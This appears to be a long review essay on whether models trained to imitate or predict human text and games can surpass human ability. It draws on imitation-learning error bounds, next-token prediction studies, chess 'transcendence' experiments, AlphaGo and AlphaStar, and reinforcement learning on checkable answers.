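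Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ on average in the situations that the expert encounters. Then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \epsilon$$

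where $J$ is the expected total cost. There are $T$ steps at which the learner could make its first mistake, and that mistake could spoil up to $T$ steps. If tasks become ten times longer, the learner has to make mistakes a hundred times less often to keep the same bound on the extra cost.

The bound describes the worst case, but such cases exist. Ross and colleagues give a formula for one in which a program predicts a sequence, using each of its outputs to predict the next. If it makes a mistake 1% of the time when given the correct previous output, the formula gives about 29 mistakes over 100 steps when it uses its own outputs, compared with one if mistakes didn't compound. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$ if the expert shows the learner what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to, and if those mistakes can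 be recovered from quickly. Ordinary pretraining text doesn't include such corrections, because its writers were not responding to the model's mistakes.

Later work suggests this problem is less serious for language models than the $T^2$ bound implies, provided the model can represent the expert. Foster and colleagues treat next-token prediction as a form of imitation learning. They prove that, with the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, the shortfall need not grow with the length of the task if the learner also uses the same network at every step and receives a total score within a fixed range. They tested this by training models to imitate programs that controlled a simulated walking robot and played an Atari game, and the shortfall did not grow with length in either. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear.

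Errors can grow again when the learner cannot represent the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token prediction can then produce a model whose squared distance from the expert grows in proportion to sequence length, even though the learner could have represented a much closer model. They also prove that, in the worst case, no training objective that sums a separate loss for each token can avoid this. They suggest that it may happen when a model of limited size has to represent all the text on the internet.

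So realizability matters even if Kosoy is wrong about what makes humans intelligent. A model that can represent the people it imitates can approach their level on both short and long tasks. Without that ability, it may match experts on tasks that take an hour but fall far behind them on tasks that take a month. That would be a reason for progress on long tasks to slow below human level, whereas the prediction score is a reason for progress to slow at human level.

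### When does a second training signal prevent a bend?

In an invented example, the best human work in the training data scores 100 on a test and a model starts at 40. Each tenfold increase in computing power spent on imitation halves the remaining gap, so the model's score rises to 70, then 85, then 92.5. It keeps getting closer to 100 but never passes this human-quality ceiling, which is set by the best data that people can provide.

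Now suppose developers have a second training signal, such as reinforcement learning on checkable answers, that adds a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase and keeps working above 100. At each step they use whichever signal adds more.

| Computing power | Imitation only | Second signal adds 10 | Second signal adds 30 | Second signal adds 30, but only from a score of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
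| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 85 | 85 | 100 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 92.5 | 95 | 130 | 115 |
| 10,000 | 96.25 | 105 | 160 | 145 |

If the second signal adds 10 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, the gains are 30, 15, 10 and 10. The model still passes the best human work, but at a third of its original rate. Developers would need to increase computing power a thousandfold to gain the 30 points that a tenfold increase used to bring. The slowdown starts well before the score reaches 100. Developers switch signals once the score is above 80, because half the remaining gap is then less than 10 points.

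If the second signal adds 30 points, the graph is a straight line through 100, even though the limit on imitation hasn't changed.

The last column represents a second signal that works only when the model is fairly good, for instance because a weaker model never succeeds, so reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen. The gains are 30, 15, 30 and 30, so progress slows for one step and then returns to its old rate. This would look like a one-off delay.

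Whether progress slows therefore depends on how much progress the second signal adds compared with the earlier rate, and on whether that signal is ready when imitation becomes less useful. The limit of imitation doesn't determine either of these.

The second signal may also work on only some tasks. If it adds 30 points on half of the test's tasks and nothing on the other half, the average score goes from 40 to 70, 92.5, 111.25 and about 128. The average gain for each tenfold increase falls from 30 points towards 15, even though progress on half of the tasks doesn't slow down.

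## Does predicting human text stop rewarding ability at human level?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He therefore rejects the view that, because people wrote the text, even a model that predicted it perfectly would need to be only as smart as they are. Some people hold this view, which goes further than Kosoy's or Cotton-Barratt's version of the imitation view.

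### Harder to predict than to write

One of his examples is a web page on which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer might multiply 17 by 19 and record "323, 17, 19". A model reads the line from left to right, so it has to predict 17 from 323. Unless it has seen the line before, it needs to factor 323, whereas the writer only had to multiply.

Suppose the smaller prime always comes first. It can't be larger than the square root of 323, which is just under 18, so there are seven candidates: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. A model that has learned this but can't factor might give each candidate a probability of 1/7, for a loss of 1.95 on the smaller prime. A model that can factor has a loss close to zero. Training therefore favours factoring, even though the writer never factored anything.

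A computer can multiply two 100-digit primes almost instantly, but factoring the product is a large computing project. Yudkowsky accepts that GPTs won't manage this factoring for primes of any significant size. He also mentions lists that pair a text with its hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the text but practically impossible to reverse. If the hash comes first, the model has to reverse it to predict the text.

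Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, and reporters write the news after it happens. An author may spend hours on a passage, while the model has only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Predicting which mistake someone will make also takes different knowledge from making it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

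In *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, Cleo Nardo argues that a perfect model of internet text would have to model everything that affects what people write, not just the people. For example, the internet contains many games played by the superhuman chess program Stockfish. Although people may have posted these games, a model could predict the moves better if it could play at Stockfish's level. Nardo claims only that human authorship doesn't rule this out, not that a language model could learn to do it. A commenter added the example of share price records, which nobody can predict perfectly.

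*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a historical example. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later used this data to discover that planets move in ellipses, which helped Newton develop his theory of gravitation. An AI that learned only from texts written up to 1601, and had to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal, would do better if it could work out when Mars would appear to turn around and move backwards through the sky. Training would reinforce whatever helped it do this, even though Brahe never found the laws that govern the planets' motion.

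*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example. Doctors can write case histories of patients with a new disease without understanding it, because they only have to record what happened. But a model that predicts what will happen to each patient needs something like a theory of the disease.

### People as predictors

If prediction is a different task from writing, people who write well may still predict badly. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Sixty people played an online game in which they read passages from web pages and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 (2020) got 56%, and even a model about 1,400 times smaller did better than every participant. Practice didn't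 help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of this gap may exist because people aren't used to tokens, which are often pieces of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, but they couldn't tell whether unfamiliarity was the reason.

Language models learn to give probabilities, not just a best guess, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 54 people. Participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens, and gave the probability that each was the real one. From these answers, the researchers estimated that people were worse at prediction than GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. This result is less certain because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring confusing.

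Language models passed human level at predicting text around 2019, when GPT-2 still wrote much less coherently than people. Much of their later improvement therefore came after they were already better than people at the task they were trained on. If prediction stopped rewarding improvement once a model predicted as well as a person, progress should have stopped around then.

The result is weaker evidence about intelligence. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have won because they can store more general knowledge than people, and that a good predictor can still be bad at planning. A model that remembers thousands of rare names will predict web pages better than someone who doesn't, even if it is no better at reasoning.

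### Comparing the tasks

Yudkowsky ends his post with the stronger claim that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human, which he calls "naked mathematical truth". One commenter agreed that predicting text doesn't limit a model to human level but thought this comparison was mostly "a type error".

The critic pointed out that one thing brains do is predict their next sensory input. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes this theory, which neuroscientists call predictive coding, as a close analogue of next-token prediction. Perfect prediction would be equally hard in both cases, since what people see and what they write can each depend on anything in the universe. The difficulty of the two tasks can be compared only at a stated level of performance, and even then neither is clearly harder. People can't predict text as well as GPT-4,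 and GPT-4 couldn't process visual input well enough to function as a typical person. A phone can store a 50,000-digit number that no person could memorise, but this doesn't make the phone more intelligent.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. He had been responding to people who think a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. The critic is right that neither task is harder than the other in every way, but Yudkowsky's claim is enough to answer those people.

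Even the narrower claim is only about what the loss rewards. The speed of progress also depends on how much of the available improvement training can reach, and on what the model writes when someone asks it to continue human text. Yudkowsky and Nardo show that ability beyond human level can lower the loss. Cotton-Barratt's doubt that real models can match the ideal predictor is about what training can reach, and the bound by Rohatgi and colleagues is about what the model writes. These claims can all be true, since people on the two sides are often answering different questions.

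### What training reaches

Nobody can train a model to the lowest possible loss, so abilities that require reaching it may never appear. The critic of Yudkowsky's post gave the example of predicting lottery numbers. People would benefit from doing this, and some try, but we learn very little from that about what people can do.

Another commenter imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games may be guessing at random, so we can't infer the program's ability from the difficulty of perfect play. A different commenter saw no reason to think that current designs could ever become extremely good predictors with a realistic size and amount of data, and thought Yudkowsky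 needed to show that this was plausible.

A defender of the post replied that greater ability still lowers the loss of a model that is already about as capable as a person, so training still pushes it towards greater ability. In the defender's view, the post's argument doesn't depend on reaching the lowest loss.

This is a better way to state Yudkowsky's argument, but it also matters how strongly the loss rewards an ability. Suppose one token in a billion is the first prime in a list like the one with 323. Learning to factor small numbers would reduce the loss on those tokens by 1.95, but the average loss over the whole collection by only about two billionths. A model of limited size would usually gain more by using the same capacity to predict something common. The loss can therefore reward superhuman ability while training produces very little of it, which is compatible with progress slowing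 near human level.

Predicting human text would reward ability beyond human level much more strongly if a single general skill improved predictions across many kinds of text. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that an AI could learn patterns of reasoning from people and then apply them faster and with fewer mistakes. But it leaves open whether today's designs, training methods and data are enough for this, and mentions research on planetary orbits as a sign that they may not be.

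Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits well also learns the laws behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and turned the positions of the planets and suns into 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (weights) to predict the next position. It did this almost perfectly for solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the true values, and 1 is a perfect match.)

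The researchers then gave the model some extra training to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law,

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. A model that used this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to predict forces, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that described its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had direct access to the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

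The same researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves and then gave them extra training to reconstruct the board. The models often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. The models had often learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the orbit model failed partly because of how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token. The model had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate map of space, it couldn't work out the distances that the force depends on.

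Fixing this wasn't enough to produce Newton's law. Liu and colleagues trained new models that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and varied how many earlier positions the models could see. They then checked how well they could read different quantities off the models' internal activity:

| Earlier positions visible | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
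| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Models that saw many earlier positions fitted an ellipse to them and continued it, as Kepler might have done. Models that saw only a few calculated something very close to Newton's force. The models that fitted an ellipse made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. In this experiment, the models that predicted best described the shape of the orbit rather than the force that explains it.

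These results weaken the Brahe example less than they might seem to, because Brahe never discovered that planets move in ellipses. A model that learned this from his journal would already have gone beyond him. The results are a bigger problem for the idea that prediction leads to general understanding, because the original orbit model couldn't use what it had learned to calculate forces. But both studies used small models trained only on orbits. A large language model is also trained on physics textbooks and many examples of people applying one law to different problems.

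We can at least see that large language models were still learning to predict text better years after they had overtaken people at it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models on a collection of its own computer code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

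It is harder to say how much prediction contributed to the mathematics. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A review of Yudkowsky's post had already called the question of what a model could do if trained only to predict human text "academic in 2024", because developers were using so many other kinds of training. But Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If he is right, it still matters a great deal whether prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond human level.

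### What the model writes

A model could contain more knowledge than any person has and still write like an ordinary person. In the earlier multiplication example, a model that could always work out that 17 × 24 is 408 would still write 398 a fifth of the time, as the people in its data did.

dxu and habryka, in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, discuss this gap between inner ability and output. dxu asks whether a model trained on human data would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output successfully mirrored human writing. habryka expects that it would, and that it would also develop many vastly superhuman abilities, such as memory for facts and skill at predicting text.

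The prompt can bring out some of this hidden ability. If a model had learned to predict Stockfish's moves, a user could tell it that the game was between two copies of Stockfish and then play the moves it predicted. This works only if the training data contains something better than human play. One sceptic argued that a model trained on every human chess game but no computer games would learn to predict what someone like Magnus Carlsen would do, and would lose badly to Stockfish.

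Another commenter replied that some chess records name the winner before listing the moves, so a good enough model trained on them might play at a superhuman level if the prompt said that its side had won. The sceptic couldn't rule out that such a model would beat the best human, but thought that it would still only be matching patterns in human games, a limitation that Stockfish doesn't have.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a more general version of this suggestion. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said one could ask a model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He argued that a model that predicts people well has to understand the thoughts and feelings behind their behaviour, so it could extrapolate to someone with far greater mental ability than the people in its data, even if no such person exists. Sutskever thought this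 should work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. A commenter on Nardo's post speculated that a prompt introducing a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem, might get a model to write a valid one.

A model may have learned how an excellent mathematician's work differs from a mediocre one's, and it could extrapolate from that difference to work better than any in its training data. It could also produce something that only looks brilliant. The pretraining score can't distinguish the two, because it measures how well the model predicts existing text, which contains no examples of work at that level.

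One critic of Sutskever's claim accepts that models can exceed human ability but expects this to become much harder. People have already explored the world and written down what they found, so a model that learns from text can learn the results without repeating the work. To learn what nobody has yet discovered, it would have to collect evidence from the world, which takes far more data for each thing learned. Similarly, a twelve-year-old can learn calculus much more easily than anyone could invent it. This objection is a reason to expect progress to slow down, though it doesn't refute Sutskever, who was talking about what is possible.

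How much progress slows may depend on how models use what they learn from people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking through the story step by step. If the second method gives a better forecast, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people take when they reason. The commenter expected each method to be better in some ways, since models have unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack, but thought copying human steps was the most useful approach for most economically valuable work. A model that predicted perfectly would have almost no use for copying people's reasoning, but the commenter expected AI to transform the world well before it got close to perfect prediction.

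## Can a model trained on human examples outperform the people it learned from?

A model can outperform the people it learned from under some conditions, even without a second training signal. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on records of chess games between weak players. Two of the three models played better than anyone whose games they had learned from. The researchers call this transcendence, meaning that a model scores higher on average than the best of the experts who produced its training data.

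### Chess models trained on weak players

The games came from Lichess, a chess website whose ratings work much like Elo ratings. The researchers trained separate 50-million-parameter models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in a game's written record. It had no access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings. When playing, it lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

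Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. Even at 1450, the 1000 model would have an expected score of 93% against the strongest players in its training data, according to the Elo formula. The 1500 model did not clearly exceed 1500.

The two successful models beat their sources only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible outputs. If the model gives output $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ it chooses that output with probability

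$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays them at those rates. At 0.5 it plays the first move 66% of the time, and at 0.1 it plays it 99% of the time. The best results in the experiment came at 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect copy can't beat the best expert at a temperature of 1, provided that all $k$ experts face the same situations and contribute equally to the data. The copy then behaves like an expert picked at random for each move, so its average score $R$ is the average of theirs:

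$$R(\text{copy}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

At a low temperature, the copy instead plays the move that the experts as a group favour most, which amounts to a majority vote.

### When does voting help?

Suppose five players each find the better of two moves 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, which happens with probability

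$$0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68$$

If five players are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 101 such players, it would be right about 98% of the time. But if all five always make the same mistakes, the group stays at 60%. Voting is harmful in positions that most players get wrong. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, with independent mistakes, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

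Weak chess players seem to make the kind of mistakes that voting removes. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to assess the 1000 model's moves in 100 games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, and the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the improvement came from large gains in a few positions. This makes sense if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

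The researchers think the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from disagreed less about which move to make. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. They found that moves varied less in the data with higher rating caps, but they could measure this only in positions that had occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

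Another possible explanation is that all three models were near the limit of what such a small network could learn. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) provides some evidence against this. Badanin tested many public chess models on Stockfish's own scale, which isn't comparable with Lichess ratings. The 1500 model scored 1733, while another network of the same size, which also learned from game records, scored 1873. Network size therefore probably wasn't what limited the 1500 model, although the two networks may have differed in other ways.

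If Zhang and colleagues are right, voting helps less as the people in the data get better, because better players agree more and often share their remaining mistakes. That would support the imitation view, but results from three rating caps are not much evidence for a general trend. The researchers also caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

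### Combining what different experts know

A model can also outperform each person it learned from by drawing on their knowledge of different subjects. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources: cancelling out individual errors by majority vote, relying on the right specialist for each question, and combining facts that no single expert knows all of. To test all three, they invented a world of fictional people and places, generated paragraphs about it from simulated experts, and trained language models on the paragraphs.

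In the voting experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. The correct answer could win with a fifth of the votes because the other votes were split among many wrong answers.

Real people often share misconceptions, so the next experiment used specialists who wrote more about the subjects they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. For two experts, $a$ and $b$, the researchers prove that a copy can beat both only if

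$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the expected score of expert $a$ on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of the writing on that question that comes from $a$. In other words, the expert who knows more about a question must tend to be the one who writes about it.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an exam with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text about their own field and the other wrote the rest, a model that copied the text exactly would score 78%, even at a temperature of 1. If each had written half the text about each field, the model would score 60%. The earlier proof that a copy can't beat the best expert doesn't apply here, because each expert's share of the text varies by field.

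The model in this example does better than either person on the whole exam, but still worse than the lawyer at law. Chatbots may look superhuman largely because of this kind of breadth, which lets them outscore any individual on a test that covers many fields without outscoring the specialists in each one.

Combining facts from different experts was harder. One expert might know which town a painter comes from and another might know who governs that town, while nobody knows who governs the painter's home town. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the individual facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert knew. It learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of the questions that required knowledge from two experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies.

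Rephrasing the individual facts in different ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%. Once the model had written the name of the town, it only had to recall a fact that one of the experts knew. More two-step examples also helped, but experts who know little can supply only a limited number of them. None of these experiments tested whether a model could discover a fact that was neither in the data nor implied by it. The researchers call this "skill discovery" and leave it for future work.

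### Chess models that play like people

Maia is a series of chess networks designed to play like people, including their mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the first versions, each of which predicts the moves of players at a chosen rating. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced these with a single network for all levels. It predicted human moves better than the first versions, and the improvement was clearest on errors and blunders. Imitating people better partly meant reproducing their mistakes better, as one would expect when networks are scored on how well they predict human moves.

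*Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a model trained on fast Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025, with every skill level equally represented. According to Badanin, Maia-3 predicts the exact move a human played 57.1% of the time, the best result so far.

Badanin also tested how well such networks play when imitating strong players. Each network below played its most probable move without looking ahead, so its rating already includes any benefit from voting. The ratings come from 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000.

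| Network | Learned from | Parameters | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSM8's copy of Magnus Carlsen | Human moves | 166 million | 1903 |
| Allie 2.0 | Human moves | 5.6 billion | 2232 |
| Maia-3, told that both players are rated 2800 | Human moves | 79 million | 2271 |
| DeepMind's smallest network | Stockfish's evaluations | 9 million | 2403 |
| DeepMind's best network | Stockfish's evaluations | 136 million | 2584 |

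Chess networks that copy people are still improving. Maia-3 is more than 600 points stronger than Maia-2, which scored 1657 on this scale. But DeepMind's smallest network, from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), beats the best of these networks despite being about 600 times smaller than Allie 2.0. It learned from a chess program's evaluations of positions instead of from human moves.

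The inability to look ahead doesn't fully explain these networks' limit. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network trained on games that a program played against itself. BT4 plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead, so a network can learn that much chess skill with the right training signal.

The copy of Carlsen is far weaker than Carlsen. At its rating, its expected score is only 36% against the limited version of Stockfish, which a world champion should beat easily. Badanin first trained a network on games between strong players, and it reached a rating of 1890. He then trained it further on Carlsen's own games, which barely changed its strength. He did the same with 13 other top players. The copy of Hikaru Nakamura became the most like its player and also lost the most strength, falling from 1890 to 1850.

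A likely reason is that game records contain players' moves but not the calculations behind them. A network that chooses each move in one pass can learn that Nakamura likes certain kinds of positions, but it can't reproduce the ten minutes he spent checking that a risky move was safe. It therefore plays risky moves without checking them. This is the failure of realizability discussed earlier, in which the learner can't represent the expert. When this happens, a model trained by imitation can level off well below the people it copies.

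### Copying and self-play in Go

DeepMind's Go programs allow a closer comparison, because their developers measured how much each part contributed. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players in 160,000 games on the online Go server KGS. The players ranked between 6 and 9 dan, on a scale that rises with skill. The network predicted 57% of their moves correctly.

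This network had an Elo rating of 1517 when it played without looking ahead. In the same tournament, a program that had reached 2 dan on KGS was rated 1298, and two that had reached 6 dan were rated about 1900. The network therefore played at roughly 3 dan, well below the people it had copied.

The developers improved on this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. After a day of playing against earlier versions of itself, the network won more than 80% of its games against the original, a gain of at least 240 points. Training the original on human moves had taken about three weeks on the same number of processors.

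The other was search through possible moves, as in classic chess programs. With only networks trained on human moves, search raised the rating from 1517 to 2416. The program played out many quick games from each position and counted the wins, so it was already getting information from the rules of Go that the human examples did not provide. Adding a network that learned from self-play to judge who was winning raised the rating to 2890, almost level with the European champion Fan Hui at 2908. A version that ran on many more machines reached 3140.

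The finished program still used the network trained only on human moves to suggest moves for its search, because it worked better for this than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. The developers thought this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

Better copying was still producing much stronger play in 2016, so these results don't show that copying had reached its limit. In one test, a larger network predicted 55.9% of human moves, compared with 54.6% for a smaller one, and won 67% of its games against a reference network, compared with 36%.

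In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more directly in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They trained one network on human moves and an identical one, AlphaGo Zero, only on games against itself. The human-trained network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves.

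The paper also gives ratings for successive versions of AlphaGo:

| Version | Learned from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | Yes, then self-play | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes, then self-play | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals in January 2017 | Yes, then self-play | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5185 |
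| AlphaGo Zero without search | No | 3055 |

Even without search, AlphaGo Zero was rated about 1,500 points above the human-trained network of 2016. Self-play accounts for only part of this gap, because the later network also had a better design. Two of the design changes each added about 600 points when the researchers tested them in programs that used search. The comparison between identical networks is therefore better evidence about the training signal than the ratings of successive versions.

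### StarCraft needed both

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes AlphaStar, an AI that learned a game where self-play was much harder to start. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to copy recorded human games, then used reinforcement learning against a large group of other AI players. They tested it anonymously on the game's official server in 2019.

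When trained only to copy human play, AlphaStar had a rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked human players but far from expert level. After 44 days of further training, its ratings for StarCraft II's three races were between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8% of ranked players. This is expert level, though not necessarily better than the best individual player.

Self-play alone did very badly in StarCraft, unlike in Go. In a simplified version of the experiment, training without human data gave a rating of 149, copying alone gave 936, and the full method gave 1,540. A StarCraft player may have to carry out thousands of steps correctly before a new strategy works, and a program that tries actions at random is unlikely ever to do this. Human examples gave AlphaStar working strategies to improve on. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also penalised it for playing too differently from people,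 so that it kept trying a wide range of strategies.

In both Go and StarCraft, programs trained only to copy humans reached the level of a good amateur, and further training took the same kind of system to expert level or beyond. Copying reached its limit below the best humans, though on the simplest version of the imitation view it would be expected to reach the top of the human range. The programs passed through the human range without stopping because their developers already had another training signal.

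### Do these results apply outside games?

Imitation is unusually easy to replace in games. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could play 4.9 million practice games against itself in three days, with a clear winner each time. Its opponent was always as strong as it was, which kept the practice useful. Nobody can try a medical treatment or a company's strategy millions of times in three days, and people may disagree about whether the result was good. The speed at which self-play overtook imitation in Go is therefore a poor guide to how quickly another training signal would overtake it in such work.

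Voting may also be less useful outside games, because it finds the answer experts give most often, and in research the best idea may be one that few people have had. If one mathematician in ten sees the right approach to a problem and the others agree on a wrong one, a model trained on their work and sampled at a low temperature will favor the wrong one. Finding the right approach requires some way to check each answer.

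Copying better work can make a model worse. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on a stronger AI model's successful attempts at tasks such as auditing payrolls and managing websites, mixed with the weaker model's own successes. The weaker model's average success rate fell from 78.0% to 63.1%, and it got worse on all seven tasks. The researchers suspect that the copied behaviour interacted badly with the software through which the model used its tools. Because the examples came from AI models, the result isn't direct evidence about learning from people.

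Other differences favour language models. They learn from people in thousands of fields, so they can gain much more than a chess network from combining specialists' knowledge. Text also contains explanations, corrections and worked solutions, whereas a game record contains only moves. A model that copies written reasoning can work through a problem in steps instead of guessing the final answer. The copy of Carlsen can't do this, which is probably one reason it is so weak.

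The evidence from chess on written reasoning is mixed. Badanin tested two language models that reason about positions in text. One, Queen, scored 2354, higher than Maia-3. The other, C1, had learned from experts' explanations and then by reinforcement learning on individual chess problems. Its skill at solving these problems did not carry over to whole games, and it won none of its 1,000 games against Stockfish.

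## What can replace imitation above human level, and at what cost?

To improve a language model beyond the people it learned from, developers need a training signal that still distinguishes better work from worse above those people's level. In games, self-play provides one. Outside games, the main candidates are reinforcement learning on checkable answers, training a model on its own slower and more careful work, and using tasks and grades that AI systems produce. Developers can combine these methods.

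### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe, each attempt at a problem scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then compares it with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

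Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, $A_i$ is 1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

This method has no obvious ceiling at human level, because the grader only has to recognise a correct answer. A proof checker will accept a valid proof that no mathematician has thought of.

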